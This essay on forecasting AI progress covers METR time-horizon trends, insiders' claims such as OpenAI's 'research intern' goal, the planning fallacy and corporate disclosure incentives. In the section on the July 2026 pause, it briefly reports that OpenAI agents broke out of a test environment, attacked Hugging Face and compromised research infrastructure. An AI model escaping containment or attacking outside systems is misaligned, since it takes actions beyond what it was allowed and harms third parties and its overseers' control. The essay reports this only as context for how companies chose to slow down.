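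That suggests some of the growth between GPT-4 and the start of 2025 came easily, but the later growth happened above the flat stretch. On the revised suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, which the flat stretch does not explain.

### What the choice of slope does

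The seven-month doubling time in METR's March 2025 paper soon looked too long for newer models. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress was faster than before but not much faster. A few months later, *METR Time Horizons* estimated about 3.5 months (105 days) from the revised data. The estimates differ partly because each new model adds a point at the end of a short series, where a single point has the most influence on the slope.

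The table's comparison starts, for convenience, from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and projects 13 months ahead, to the end of 2026.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Projected 50% horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | March 2025 paper | 19 hours |
| 131 days | revised suite, models since 2023 | 43 hours |
| 4 months | common round figure for recent models | 51 hours |
| 89 days | revised suite, models since 2024 | 118 hours |

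The slowest and fastest trend lines differ by a factor of six after little more than a year. The starting figure is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a four-month doubling time, that interval alone produces forecasts from 27 to 116 hours.

The starting point of an extrapolation matters as much as its slope. If time horizons double every seven months from the 50 minutes of early 2025, they reach less than seven hours by late 2026. Starting from Opus 4.5 with the same doubling time gives 19 hours, because that model was already well above the old trend line.

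Forecasters who extrapolated the long-run trend soon fell behind. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

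Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5 onward, models would have reached that level in late October; doubling every four months would have got them there in early June. On the stricter 80% measure, most forecasters on Todd's panel had expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. Todd had often forecast a midpoint between the old trend and the faster one, and regretted it.

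The steepest trend line also predicted poorly. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's update of November 20, 2026 put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week, with time horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Twelve months after Opus 4.5, the line that doubled every seven months stood at about 17 hours, the four-month line at 43 and the 89-day line at 93. The four-month line came closest to a 40-hour week, but METR had changed its tasks again in the meantime, and the revision of early 2026 had moved GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

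### Long tasks and real work

METR's estimates for the strongest models of early 2026 were poor because its suite had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which left few tasks to set an upper limit, and the interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For Mythos Preview, the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people 16 hours or more. METR's human testers had timed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the other lengths were estimates.

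The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR also added open-ended work, on which models did worse. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America links this to training, since reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once and is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction.

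Time horizons may stop making sense as a measure for very long tasks. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide up a month-long software project fairly well. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size, with some AI agents assigning work to others. Its measured time horizon would then rise sharply without any jump in its underlying ability. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

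*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader objection, using OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared the 80% horizons in that data with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models on September 1, 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying a real-world horizon of about 12 minutes.

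A constant gap of this kind would have little effect on a forecast of the growth rate. If real work were always 33 times as hard as the benchmark, real-world horizons would trail the benchmark by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

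A gap could appear even if the benchmark trend is right. Staff may give a better model harder work, and some of the tasks in company data may be impossible for anyone, though Naam addresses this second objection. Naam also has almost no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Still, METR's own follow-up research also found a gap, with agents doing substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. A forecaster can use the time-horizon line to predict the next measurement on tasks with checkable answers, but should be much less confident in using it to predict when a job will be automated.

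### Does automated research bend the line?

All the lines in the table assume a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling could take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite at the end of them. No real process does that, but the example shows how much a small, persistent acceleration matters in the long run.

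Whether growth is accelerating or constant makes little difference at first. Starting from 320 minutes, the accelerating line reaches 71 hours after 13 months and the constant one reaches 51, a difference far too small to detect with intervals as wide as the one for Mythos Preview. After 24 months the accelerating line is more than six times as high as the constant one. If growth is accelerating, much of the acceleration will have happened before anyone can tell the two lines apart on the plot.

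The best direct evidence that progress has sped up beyond the earlier trend is METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributes most of the gain to AI doing AI research and saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. The public time-horizon data do not show a recent doubling of pace, because their doubling time of 3.6 months is about what *METR Time Horizons* had already found for 2024 and 2025. The two results can both be right, since the assessment covers one company's progress on a different scale, and a line fitted to two or three years of public models would dilute a change that began in late 2025.

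Two well-known commentators drew opposite conclusions in November 2026. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics, and he expects AI development to advance in the same way.

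The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast in a debate that Patel published on November 27. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He has argued since 2025 that research depends on both researchers and compute for experiments, so adding automated researchers without adding chips brings diminishing returns.

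Erdil's argument implies that if waiting for experiments takes up 40% of a research project, even instant thinking and coding could make the project only 2.5 times as fast. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up is compatible with such a limit or with no limit, but a fivefold speed-up would rule out a 2.5-fold limit. Patel's side can reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose them more carefully and write more efficient code, so the 40% would shrink too.

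Patel's comparison with mathematics is strongest where a computer can score the result, for example by checking a formal proof or measuring how well a model predicts text. It is weaker for choosing which experiments to run, where METR's November results showed models still behind people. A forecaster's choice between a straight trend line and a bending one should therefore depend mainly on how closely AI research resembles mathematics. The Anthropic assessment does not settle this question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

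## Outcomes that insiders control

Trend extrapolation ignores what any particular company plans to do next. Insiders know their own company's plans and can often help carry them out. A chief executive who announces a new model for June is expressing an intention as well as a belief, and whether the model arrives on time depends partly on that executive's later decisions.

An outsider extending a trend line revises the forecast when the facts differ, but a company that falls behind its own target can try to change the facts by moving staff onto the project, buying more chips or launching a less finished product. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this difference in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the detective corrects his record. If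 the man's own list says butter, he made his mistake in the shop, and changing the list won't help.

Insiders' control over outcomes affects what their track record shows. Someone who is often right about rivals or the job market probably understands them well, but a company that often meets its own targets may choose easy ones or work hardest on those it has announced. It can also miss a target despite good foresight because it decided something else mattered more.

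### From release dates to the job market

The table sorts common subjects of insider claims by how far a company controls them.

| Control | Outcome | What the company decides | What it does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Release dates | When to launch, and in what state | Whether a safety problem turns up first |
| High | Compute bought | Which contracts to sign | Whether suppliers deliver on time |
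| High | Benchmarks to train for | Which skills get the training effort | How far the gains carry over to other work |
| High | AI use inside the company | Staff access and budgets | Whether more use produces better research |
| Partial | Whether a research approach works | How many people and chips to assign | The result of the experiment |
| Low | Rivals' progress | Its own pace and what it publishes | Rivals' budgets and ideas |
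| Low | Adoption and jobs | Price and product design | Whether employers reorganise their work |
| Low | Law | Lobbying and voluntary commitments | What legislatures and courts do |

Even release dates can slip. In a livestream on October 28, 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), Altman said he expected ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" in December and was unsure only of the day, but it was not released that month.

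Claims about compute vary in how firm they are. Altman said on the livestream that OpenAI had committed to a little over 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over many years. He also said that OpenAI hoped to build an "infrastructure factory" that would add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion per gigawatt. The existing commitments average about $47 billion per gigawatt, so if the two figures cover the same costs, the factory would have to cut them by more than half. A forecaster can add signed contracts to a compute projection, with some allowance for late construction. The factory is less firm because OpenAI was not yet committing to it, and Altman said it would need a lot of innovation, partners and revenue growth.

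A company can raise a benchmark score quickly by choosing to train for it. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research with more focus, but has prioritized automating AI research and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). An insider's prediction of a mathematics score may therefore reflect what they expect the company to prioritize next year. Pachocki also writes that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, so a company can meet a benchmark target while its models improve less at other skills.

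The outcome that companies control most is how much AI their own staff use. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, the company's coding agent, as OpenAI spends on hiring researchers, according to The Information. Whether that happens is largely a budget decision. The median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from around $150 in early July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, guessed that the jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A newer model can also cost more per word of output, which would raise spending even if staff gave it no more work.

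Research results are harder to control. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. Money and staff improve the odds, and he believes that better algorithms tend to come with more compute, but OpenAI's long struggle to scale up pretraining shows that they don't guarantee success. Insiders' forecasts are probably most accurate when the improvements they depend on already exist. Altman said on the livestream that OpenAI develops many improvements separately and can predict fairly well what they will achieve together. Claims about next year's model may therefore rest on finished results, unlike claims about 2030, which depend on research nobody has done yet.

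Insiders have the least control over what happens outside the company, and they can misjudge even their own customers. Altman admitted that people had formed relationships with chatbots in ways OpenAI hadn't expected, and complaints about OpenAI's handling of an older model, GPT-4o, took up much of the livestream's question time.

Some claims cover both outcomes that insiders control and outcomes they don't. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would soon write most code, the company could do a lot to make that happen in its own offices but very little at a bank.

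### OpenAI's research intern

The best-known case of a lab setting a dated goal for AI research and then reporting on it also comes from the October 2025 livestream, where Pachocki said OpenAI was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates. Altman called them "plausible" and recalled that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". He later posted that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

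The day after the livestream, The Information called the goal Pachocki's "very specific prediction". He had given a specific date, but neither he nor Altman had given a probability, and "plausible" could mean 30% or 70%.

They had not given a precise test either. Pachocki said the interns would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers by using a significant amount of compute. Altman wrote that they would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the near-term aim was an intern that could handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-on experiments.

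On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves out the number of chips and the follow-on experiments, which were part of the October version. Someone who expected, from the October version, an intern that suggests what to try next could reasonably say that the September system falls short of that.

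OpenAI's main figure was that, by mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, summed across all agents running at once. A researcher who keeps four agents running for a little over six hours reaches that total, whether or not the agents produce anything useful. Running time shows how much work OpenAI gives its agents, but it does not show that research output has tripled.

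Other figures come closer to measuring results. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and posts in a main internal channel for technical help declined. One team stopped holding support sessions because so few people came. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Excluding uncertain cases, success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

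OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and said that the easiest numbers to collect are hard to interpret. It noted that its available compute had grown a lot, which could explain part of the rise in experiments. It also said that the overall pace of progress would probably not rise as much as usage, because the tasks that are hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time. The company reported that high-level planning remained a minimal share of what agents did and that people still chose the research priorities.

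A follow-up in November added success rates for agents working without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March and 35% in October. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the gain may come from better choices of task. Performance also varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running finished models).

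Whether OpenAI met its goal depends heavily on how it defined an intern. If it had defined an intern as a system that completes half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks on its own, it would have missed the September date. If the log-odds of success keep rising at their average rate between March and October, agents will reach 50% around the end of January 2027, about four months late. Requiring unaided work on tasks lasting several days would push the date back further.

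### When a company grades itself

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade, and that nobody outside the company can check the work. A likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose an outsider in August put the chance of OpenAI having a system that fits the published definition at 50%. If OpenAI would announce success 95% of the time with such a system and 60% of the time without one, the announcement raises the estimate to 61%. If it would announce success only 30% of the time without one, the estimate rises to 76%.

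Some evidence favours the lower rate of false announcements. OpenAI had said publicly that it might fail, which made failure less embarrassing, and a company determined to claim success would be unlikely to publish how often people had to rescue its agents. But OpenAI had an interest in being seen to lead in automated research, and without a precise test set in advance, it was free to choose one that it passed.

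The best outside support comes from METR, which reportedly measured a work-week time horizon for recent models in November. That fits the part of the definition about tasks lasting a few days, but it doesn't show that such agents speed up OpenAI's research, which is how Pachocki originally described the goal. Gear Live suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before, a test that doesn't depend on OpenAI's internal figures.

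Even a fully verified success would be little evidence that OpenAI could see further than outsiders. When Pachocki announced the goal, GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extrapolating thirteen months from GPT-5's release gives about 8 hours with the original seven-month doubling time, and about 17 hours with the 135-day doubling time that outsiders had already estimated for 2025. That is one to two working days, compared with "a few days" in OpenAI's definition, so the goal was only somewhat more ambitious than the public trend.

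Pachocki had reasoned in a similar way. He told viewers that current models could do tasks that take people about five hours, that he expected this length to keep growing rapidly, and that OpenAI planned around the growth. His goal was therefore already based partly on trend extrapolation, and a forecaster who averaged it with METR's trend line would have counted much of the same evidence twice. OpenAI's decisions about staff, chips and access to models were new information, and they mattered most for whether the company would be using such agents heavily by September.

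### The pause of July 2026

A company can also choose to slow down. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security and monitoring. Until August 6, most of the computing time for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

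On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the top risk category in its safety framework. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. Other models received 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop, implying that the total fell by only about 2%. A forecaster tracking OpenAI's total compute would hardly have noticed the restrictions, even though they sharply reduced the computing power for the company's strongest model.

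OpenAI chose to pause for two weeks after its agents broke out, and no trend line could have predicted that choice. The pause also shows a weakness in insiders' predicted dates, which usually assume that the company will want to keep going. Two weeks made little difference to a goal set more than ten months ahead, and OpenAI still announced success in September, but a six-month pause would have mattered much more. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, and that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, though that also depends on rival companies he doesn't control.

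### The planning fallacy

Control over a project does not make people good at predicting when they will finish it. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have usually run late.

The best-known experiments are by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students who were writing honours theses when they expected to finish. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. When asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they gave an average of 48.6 days, still about a week less than they needed. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

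Later experiments in the same paper looked for the cause. When students thought aloud while making a prediction, they mostly described the steps they planned to take and seldom mentioned how earlier projects had gone. They blamed past delays on events that seemed unlikely to happen again, such as a broken computer. When Buehler and colleagues told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the optimism disappeared. Observers who predicted other people's completion times relied more on the past and expected the work to take longer than it did.

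In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe the same mistake in a group of experts. A team writing a school curriculum expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member knew of many similar teams, but his estimate was as hopeful as everybody else's. When asked about those teams a moment later, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. His own team finished eight years later. Kahneman and Lovallo call reasoning from a project's own details the "inside view" and reasoning from the record of similar projects the "outside view".

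AI insiders are especially prone to underestimating how long their projects will take because they know their own plans in detail. They can easily imagine a promising experiment succeeding, but they can't foresee the failed training run that might delay it. The usual remedy is to check how late the company's last ten projects were, which an outsider can often do as well as an insider by comparing past announcements with release dates.

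The experiments also give outsiders reason to be careful, because the observers expected too much delay, as most outside forecasters of AI did in Todd's comparison. But theses are only loosely comparable to AI research, because a student's writing speed stays about the same from month to month, while an AI company's tools may improve during a project, which could make up for part of the usual delay.

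Announcing an early date can sometimes bring the result forward. In *Finishing on Time* (2010), Buehler, Johanna Peetz and Griffin led some people to make more optimistic predictions than others. The optimistic group finished earlier on tasks they could do in a single session. On tasks with steps spread over several occasions, they started earlier but finished no sooner. If the finding carries over to companies, a public date should help most with short, well-understood jobs, such as preparing a finished model for launch, and least with open-ended research.

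### Earnings guidance

Company earnings offer a longer record of insiders and outsiders forecasting the same thing. Managers of listed companies often publish a forecast of the year's profit per share, known as guidance, and stock analysts at banks publish their own. The company's accounts later show whose forecast was closer.

In *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (2012), Amy Hutton, Lian Fen Lee and Susan Shu compared how accurately managers and analysts forecast the same companies' annual profits. Analysts did better when a company's fortunes moved closely with wider economic factors, such as national output or energy prices. Managers did better when profits depended on their own decisions, which outsiders could not easily anticipate. This happened when a company had unusually large stocks of unsold goods or spare production capacity, or was making a loss, because managers then had to choose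 whether to cut prices, close plants or write down assets. Hutton, Lee and Shu found no evidence that analysts knew more than managers about the industry as a whole.

The pattern matches a ranking of AI outcomes by how much insiders control them. It suggests trusting a lab's insiders over trend lines on the lab's next release or its own use of AI, and trusting them much less on how quickly the economy will adopt AI. It gives less guidance on the pace of the AI industry, because neither managers nor analysts had a clear lead at the industry level in the earnings study.

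Managers can also make their own forecasts come true. Ron Kasznik's *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (1999) found that managers who had forecast too much profit tended to use accounting choices to raise reported profit towards the forecast. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), a survey of financial executives by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. An accurate profit forecast can therefore hide a weaker business.

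An AI lab has similar options. It can train for the benchmark it named, launch a model early under the promised name, or give staff larger agent budgets. The temptation may be similar, but the checks are weaker, because companies report profit on a fixed date under accounting rules and with outside auditors, while nobody audits whether a system counts as a research intern.

### Telling a plan from a forecast

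A quick way to tell a plan from a forecast is to replace the speaker's company with a rival's. "Our goal is that Google will have a research intern by September" makes no sense, so the original sentence was a plan. In the same livestream, Pachocki said it was possible that deep learning systems were less than a decade away from superintelligence. That claim would make as much sense about any company's systems, so it is a forecast, and OpenAI's ability to meet its own goals does little to support it.

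It also helps to ask what the speaker would do if they learned that the event was likely to come late. The claim is a forecast if they would only change the date, but a plan if they would move 50 engineers to the project. If it is a plan, the forecaster should find out whether the company can spare the engineers.

Forecasters should ask for a probability and for a date by which the speaker is almost sure the event will have happened. A speaker who can give only one date is probably describing a plan. Even the almost-sure date may be too early, as the students' worst-case estimates were. The rule for judging success should exist before the result, and someone outside the company should be able to apply it. The intern goal had no such rule in October 2025, so people can still disagree about whether OpenAI met it.

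Many claims are part plan and part forecast, which are easier to judge separately. Suppose a lab announces that in a year it will have an agent that can run a month-long research project. A forecaster might put the chance that the lab keeps the project going at 90%, the chance that the approach works in time at 50%, and the chance that no safety pause or new rule delays it past the deadline at 85%. Multiplying these invented figures gives about 38%. The insider's word is most useful for the 90% estimate, which concerns the company's own intentions. Public trends and the lab's record of delays mainly inform the 50% estimate. For the 85% estimate, the forecaster has little to go on beyond a handful of incidents such as the one in July 2026.

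## How companies choose what to say in public

A company has a large influence on which of its employees' claims reach the public. Suppose ten senior researchers at a lab expect AI to match them in 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2040. Their median forecast is 2031. If the three with the earliest dates give all the interviews, the median forecast the public hears is 2028, even though all ten are honest. This can happen without any company policy, because researchers who expect little to happen soon have less to talk about in interviews.

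A company can also limit what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements after the news site Vox reported on them.

Results are also reported selectively, sometimes by people outside the company. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 72% of trials on a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences. It also reported that the rate of full success fell to 4.4% without two bugs, since fixed, that the model had used almost every time. Some enthusiastic commentators repeated only the 72% figure.

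### Reasons to overstate

Companies spend heavily on training a leading model before it earns anything, so they have to persuade investors to fund products that don't exist yet. Researchers with several job offers often prefer the lab they think will succeed first, and business customers want a supplier that will still be ahead in three years. Governments pay more attention to an event two years away than one ten years away. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI, its term for AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. In the same submission it asked for stricter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry.

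An incentive to exaggerate doesn't show that a claim is false. In early January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". About two weeks later he was at the White House to announce Stargate, a data-centre project that needed up to $500 billion. But shortly before he wrote that sentence, OpenAI had also announced o3, which scored far higher than earlier models on FrontierMath. Altman could have written it to attract investors or because of what the company had discovered, and a forecaster can't tell which from the timing.

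The clearest documented overstatement came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that contained the solutions, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

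Weil seems to have misunderstood the website, and there is no sign that he meant to mislead anyone, but he posted the good news before checking it with Bloom. If OpenAI's staff had instead overlooked a real proof, they would have had nothing to post. Honest errors therefore reach the public more often when they make the company look good. Less than a year later, OpenAI's models were solving open problems, so Weil was wrong about GPT-5 but close to right about the direction of progress.

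### Reasons to understate

A company that reports a dangerous ability invites regulation. It may also create more work for itself. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, requires extra safeguards before the company releases a model rated "high" for risk. Publishing technical details helps rivals, and startling results can alarm the public or a whole profession.

In most documented cases, companies withheld information rather than understating their progress. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it for safety research. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it did not want to speed up AI progress. Anyone who judged the state of the art in mid-2022 from public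 products alone would have underestimated it.

Concern about how mathematicians would react affected the timing of a more recent announcement. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on August 28 had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company's mathematicians were surprised, and staff were discussing how to inform the field. OpenAI published the papers 15 days later.

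Critics can catch an overstatement by checking it, as Bloom did, but an understatement usually comes to light only if the company later reveals what it had. The public record therefore probably contains too few cases of understatement, and a forecaster can't estimate how common it is by counting the known ones.

### Did labs hide dangerous abilities in 2025?

Some forecasters expected labs to keep quiet about risky abilities. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress over the year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's analysis describes them as fairly junior, with half expecting machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close for most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best score was 35% at the start, and it rose to 82%, compared with a median forecast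 of 62%. In log-odds, the score rose by about 2.1, roughly twice the 1.1 that the median forecast implied.

Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts. Many thought labs would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, since a model that does well on it might also be able to attack real systems. Respondents' median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

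These results are weak evidence that labs are candid about danger. Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they hadn't extended the existing trend. Epoch AI thinks the expectation of under-reporting explains only a small part of the error in the weapons forecasts. The same reasoning would have applied to OpenAI's ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy, yet most respondents correctly expected those to rise. The larger mistake was underestimating how much models could help people without expertise in biology.

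A higher rating can also reflect caution rather than measured ability. When OpenAI first treated a model as high-risk for biology, in July 2025, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI can change the rating system too. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025, so the survey's question about that risk never got an answer.

The survey shows that labs still reported on hacking ability in 2025, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they published their best results. A lab with an unpublished score of 90% might publish 82% just as readily as a lab whose best score was 82%.

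### When silence is bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if disclosure is free and anyone can check what a company discloses, nearly all companies will disclose, because audiences should treat silence as bad news.

Suppose five labs score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a test, and the public assumes that any silent lab scored the average, 50. The labs with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The other three average 30, so once the public realises this, the lab with 50 gains by publishing too. The last two then average 20, so the lab with 30 publishes. Only the lab with 10 stays silent, and the public can infer that its score is low. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios found part of this pattern in American salad dressings. Before fat labels became compulsory, low-fat brands listed their fat content on the bottle, while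 many of the fattier brands did not.

AI labs don't meet several of the conditions this result depends on. Disclosure has a cost for them, as Pachocki pointed out when he published OpenAI's loss figures where rivals could see them. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when disclosure is costly, companies publish only news good enough to justify the cost, so silence can hide mediocre or even fairly good results. The public also often doesn't know whether a lab has run a test. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad results can then hide among those that have no results.

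The audience also has to agree on what good news is. Investors may like a high score on a test of biological knowledge, while regulators may find it worrying. If a lab doesn't publish its score, an outsider can't tell whether the model did badly, did alarmingly well or never took the test. The audience must also be suspicious enough of silence. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found in a laboratory experiment (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021) that people who received no report didn't lower their estimates as much as they should have.

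A missing benchmark score is most informative when the company normally reports that benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the first benchmark listed in Anthropic's 2025 model announcements was often SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. If a company that usually reports this score released a coding model without it, forecasters would have good reason to suspect that the model did poorly or that the benchmark was saturated. They could infer much less from a missing result for a secret project.

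### When talk is cheap

Most insider forecasts can't be checked when they are made. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't, faces no penalty for lying, and wants the listener to act somewhat differently from how the truth would justify. It shows that such a speaker can convey only rough categories, which become rougher as the two sides' interests diverge.

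Suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the speaker always wants the listener to act as if it were 10 points higher. If listeners believed exact numbers, the speaker would add 10, listeners would learn to subtract 10, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But the speaker can still credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", which listeners take to mean about 15 and about 65. A speaker whose true figure is 20 would like listeners to believe 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so that speaker truthfully says "below 30". If the speaker wants listeners to overestimate by 25 points or more, listeners learn nothing from any message.

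For AI, this suggests that when a chief executive with shares to sell predicts superintelligence in 2029, a forecaster should take it to mean something like "fairly soon". The exact year adds little unless the speaker gives evidence for it.

This theory doesn't fit AI labs perfectly either, because it assumes that the listener knows how far, and in which direction, the speaker wants to mislead. An insider may want investors to think advanced AI is close and regulators to think it is manageable. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) shows that a speaker who would mislead either audience in private may tell both the truth in public. A company's public prediction of rapid acceleration may attract investors but also invite regulation, so it deserves somewhat more trust than the same words in a private pitch. It deserves less extra trust when the company would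 also welcome the government's attention, as Anthropic would have if officials had granted its requests for chip controls and electric power.

Insiders also speak repeatedly, so the risk of a reputation for being wrong could restrain them. That works only if people track how accurate their predictions are, which is hard when so few have come due. The law can punish false statements more directly.

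### What a false statement costs

The table ranks four common settings from least to most costly under US law, at least for a company about to sell shares to the public.

| Setting | Who can act on a false statement | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
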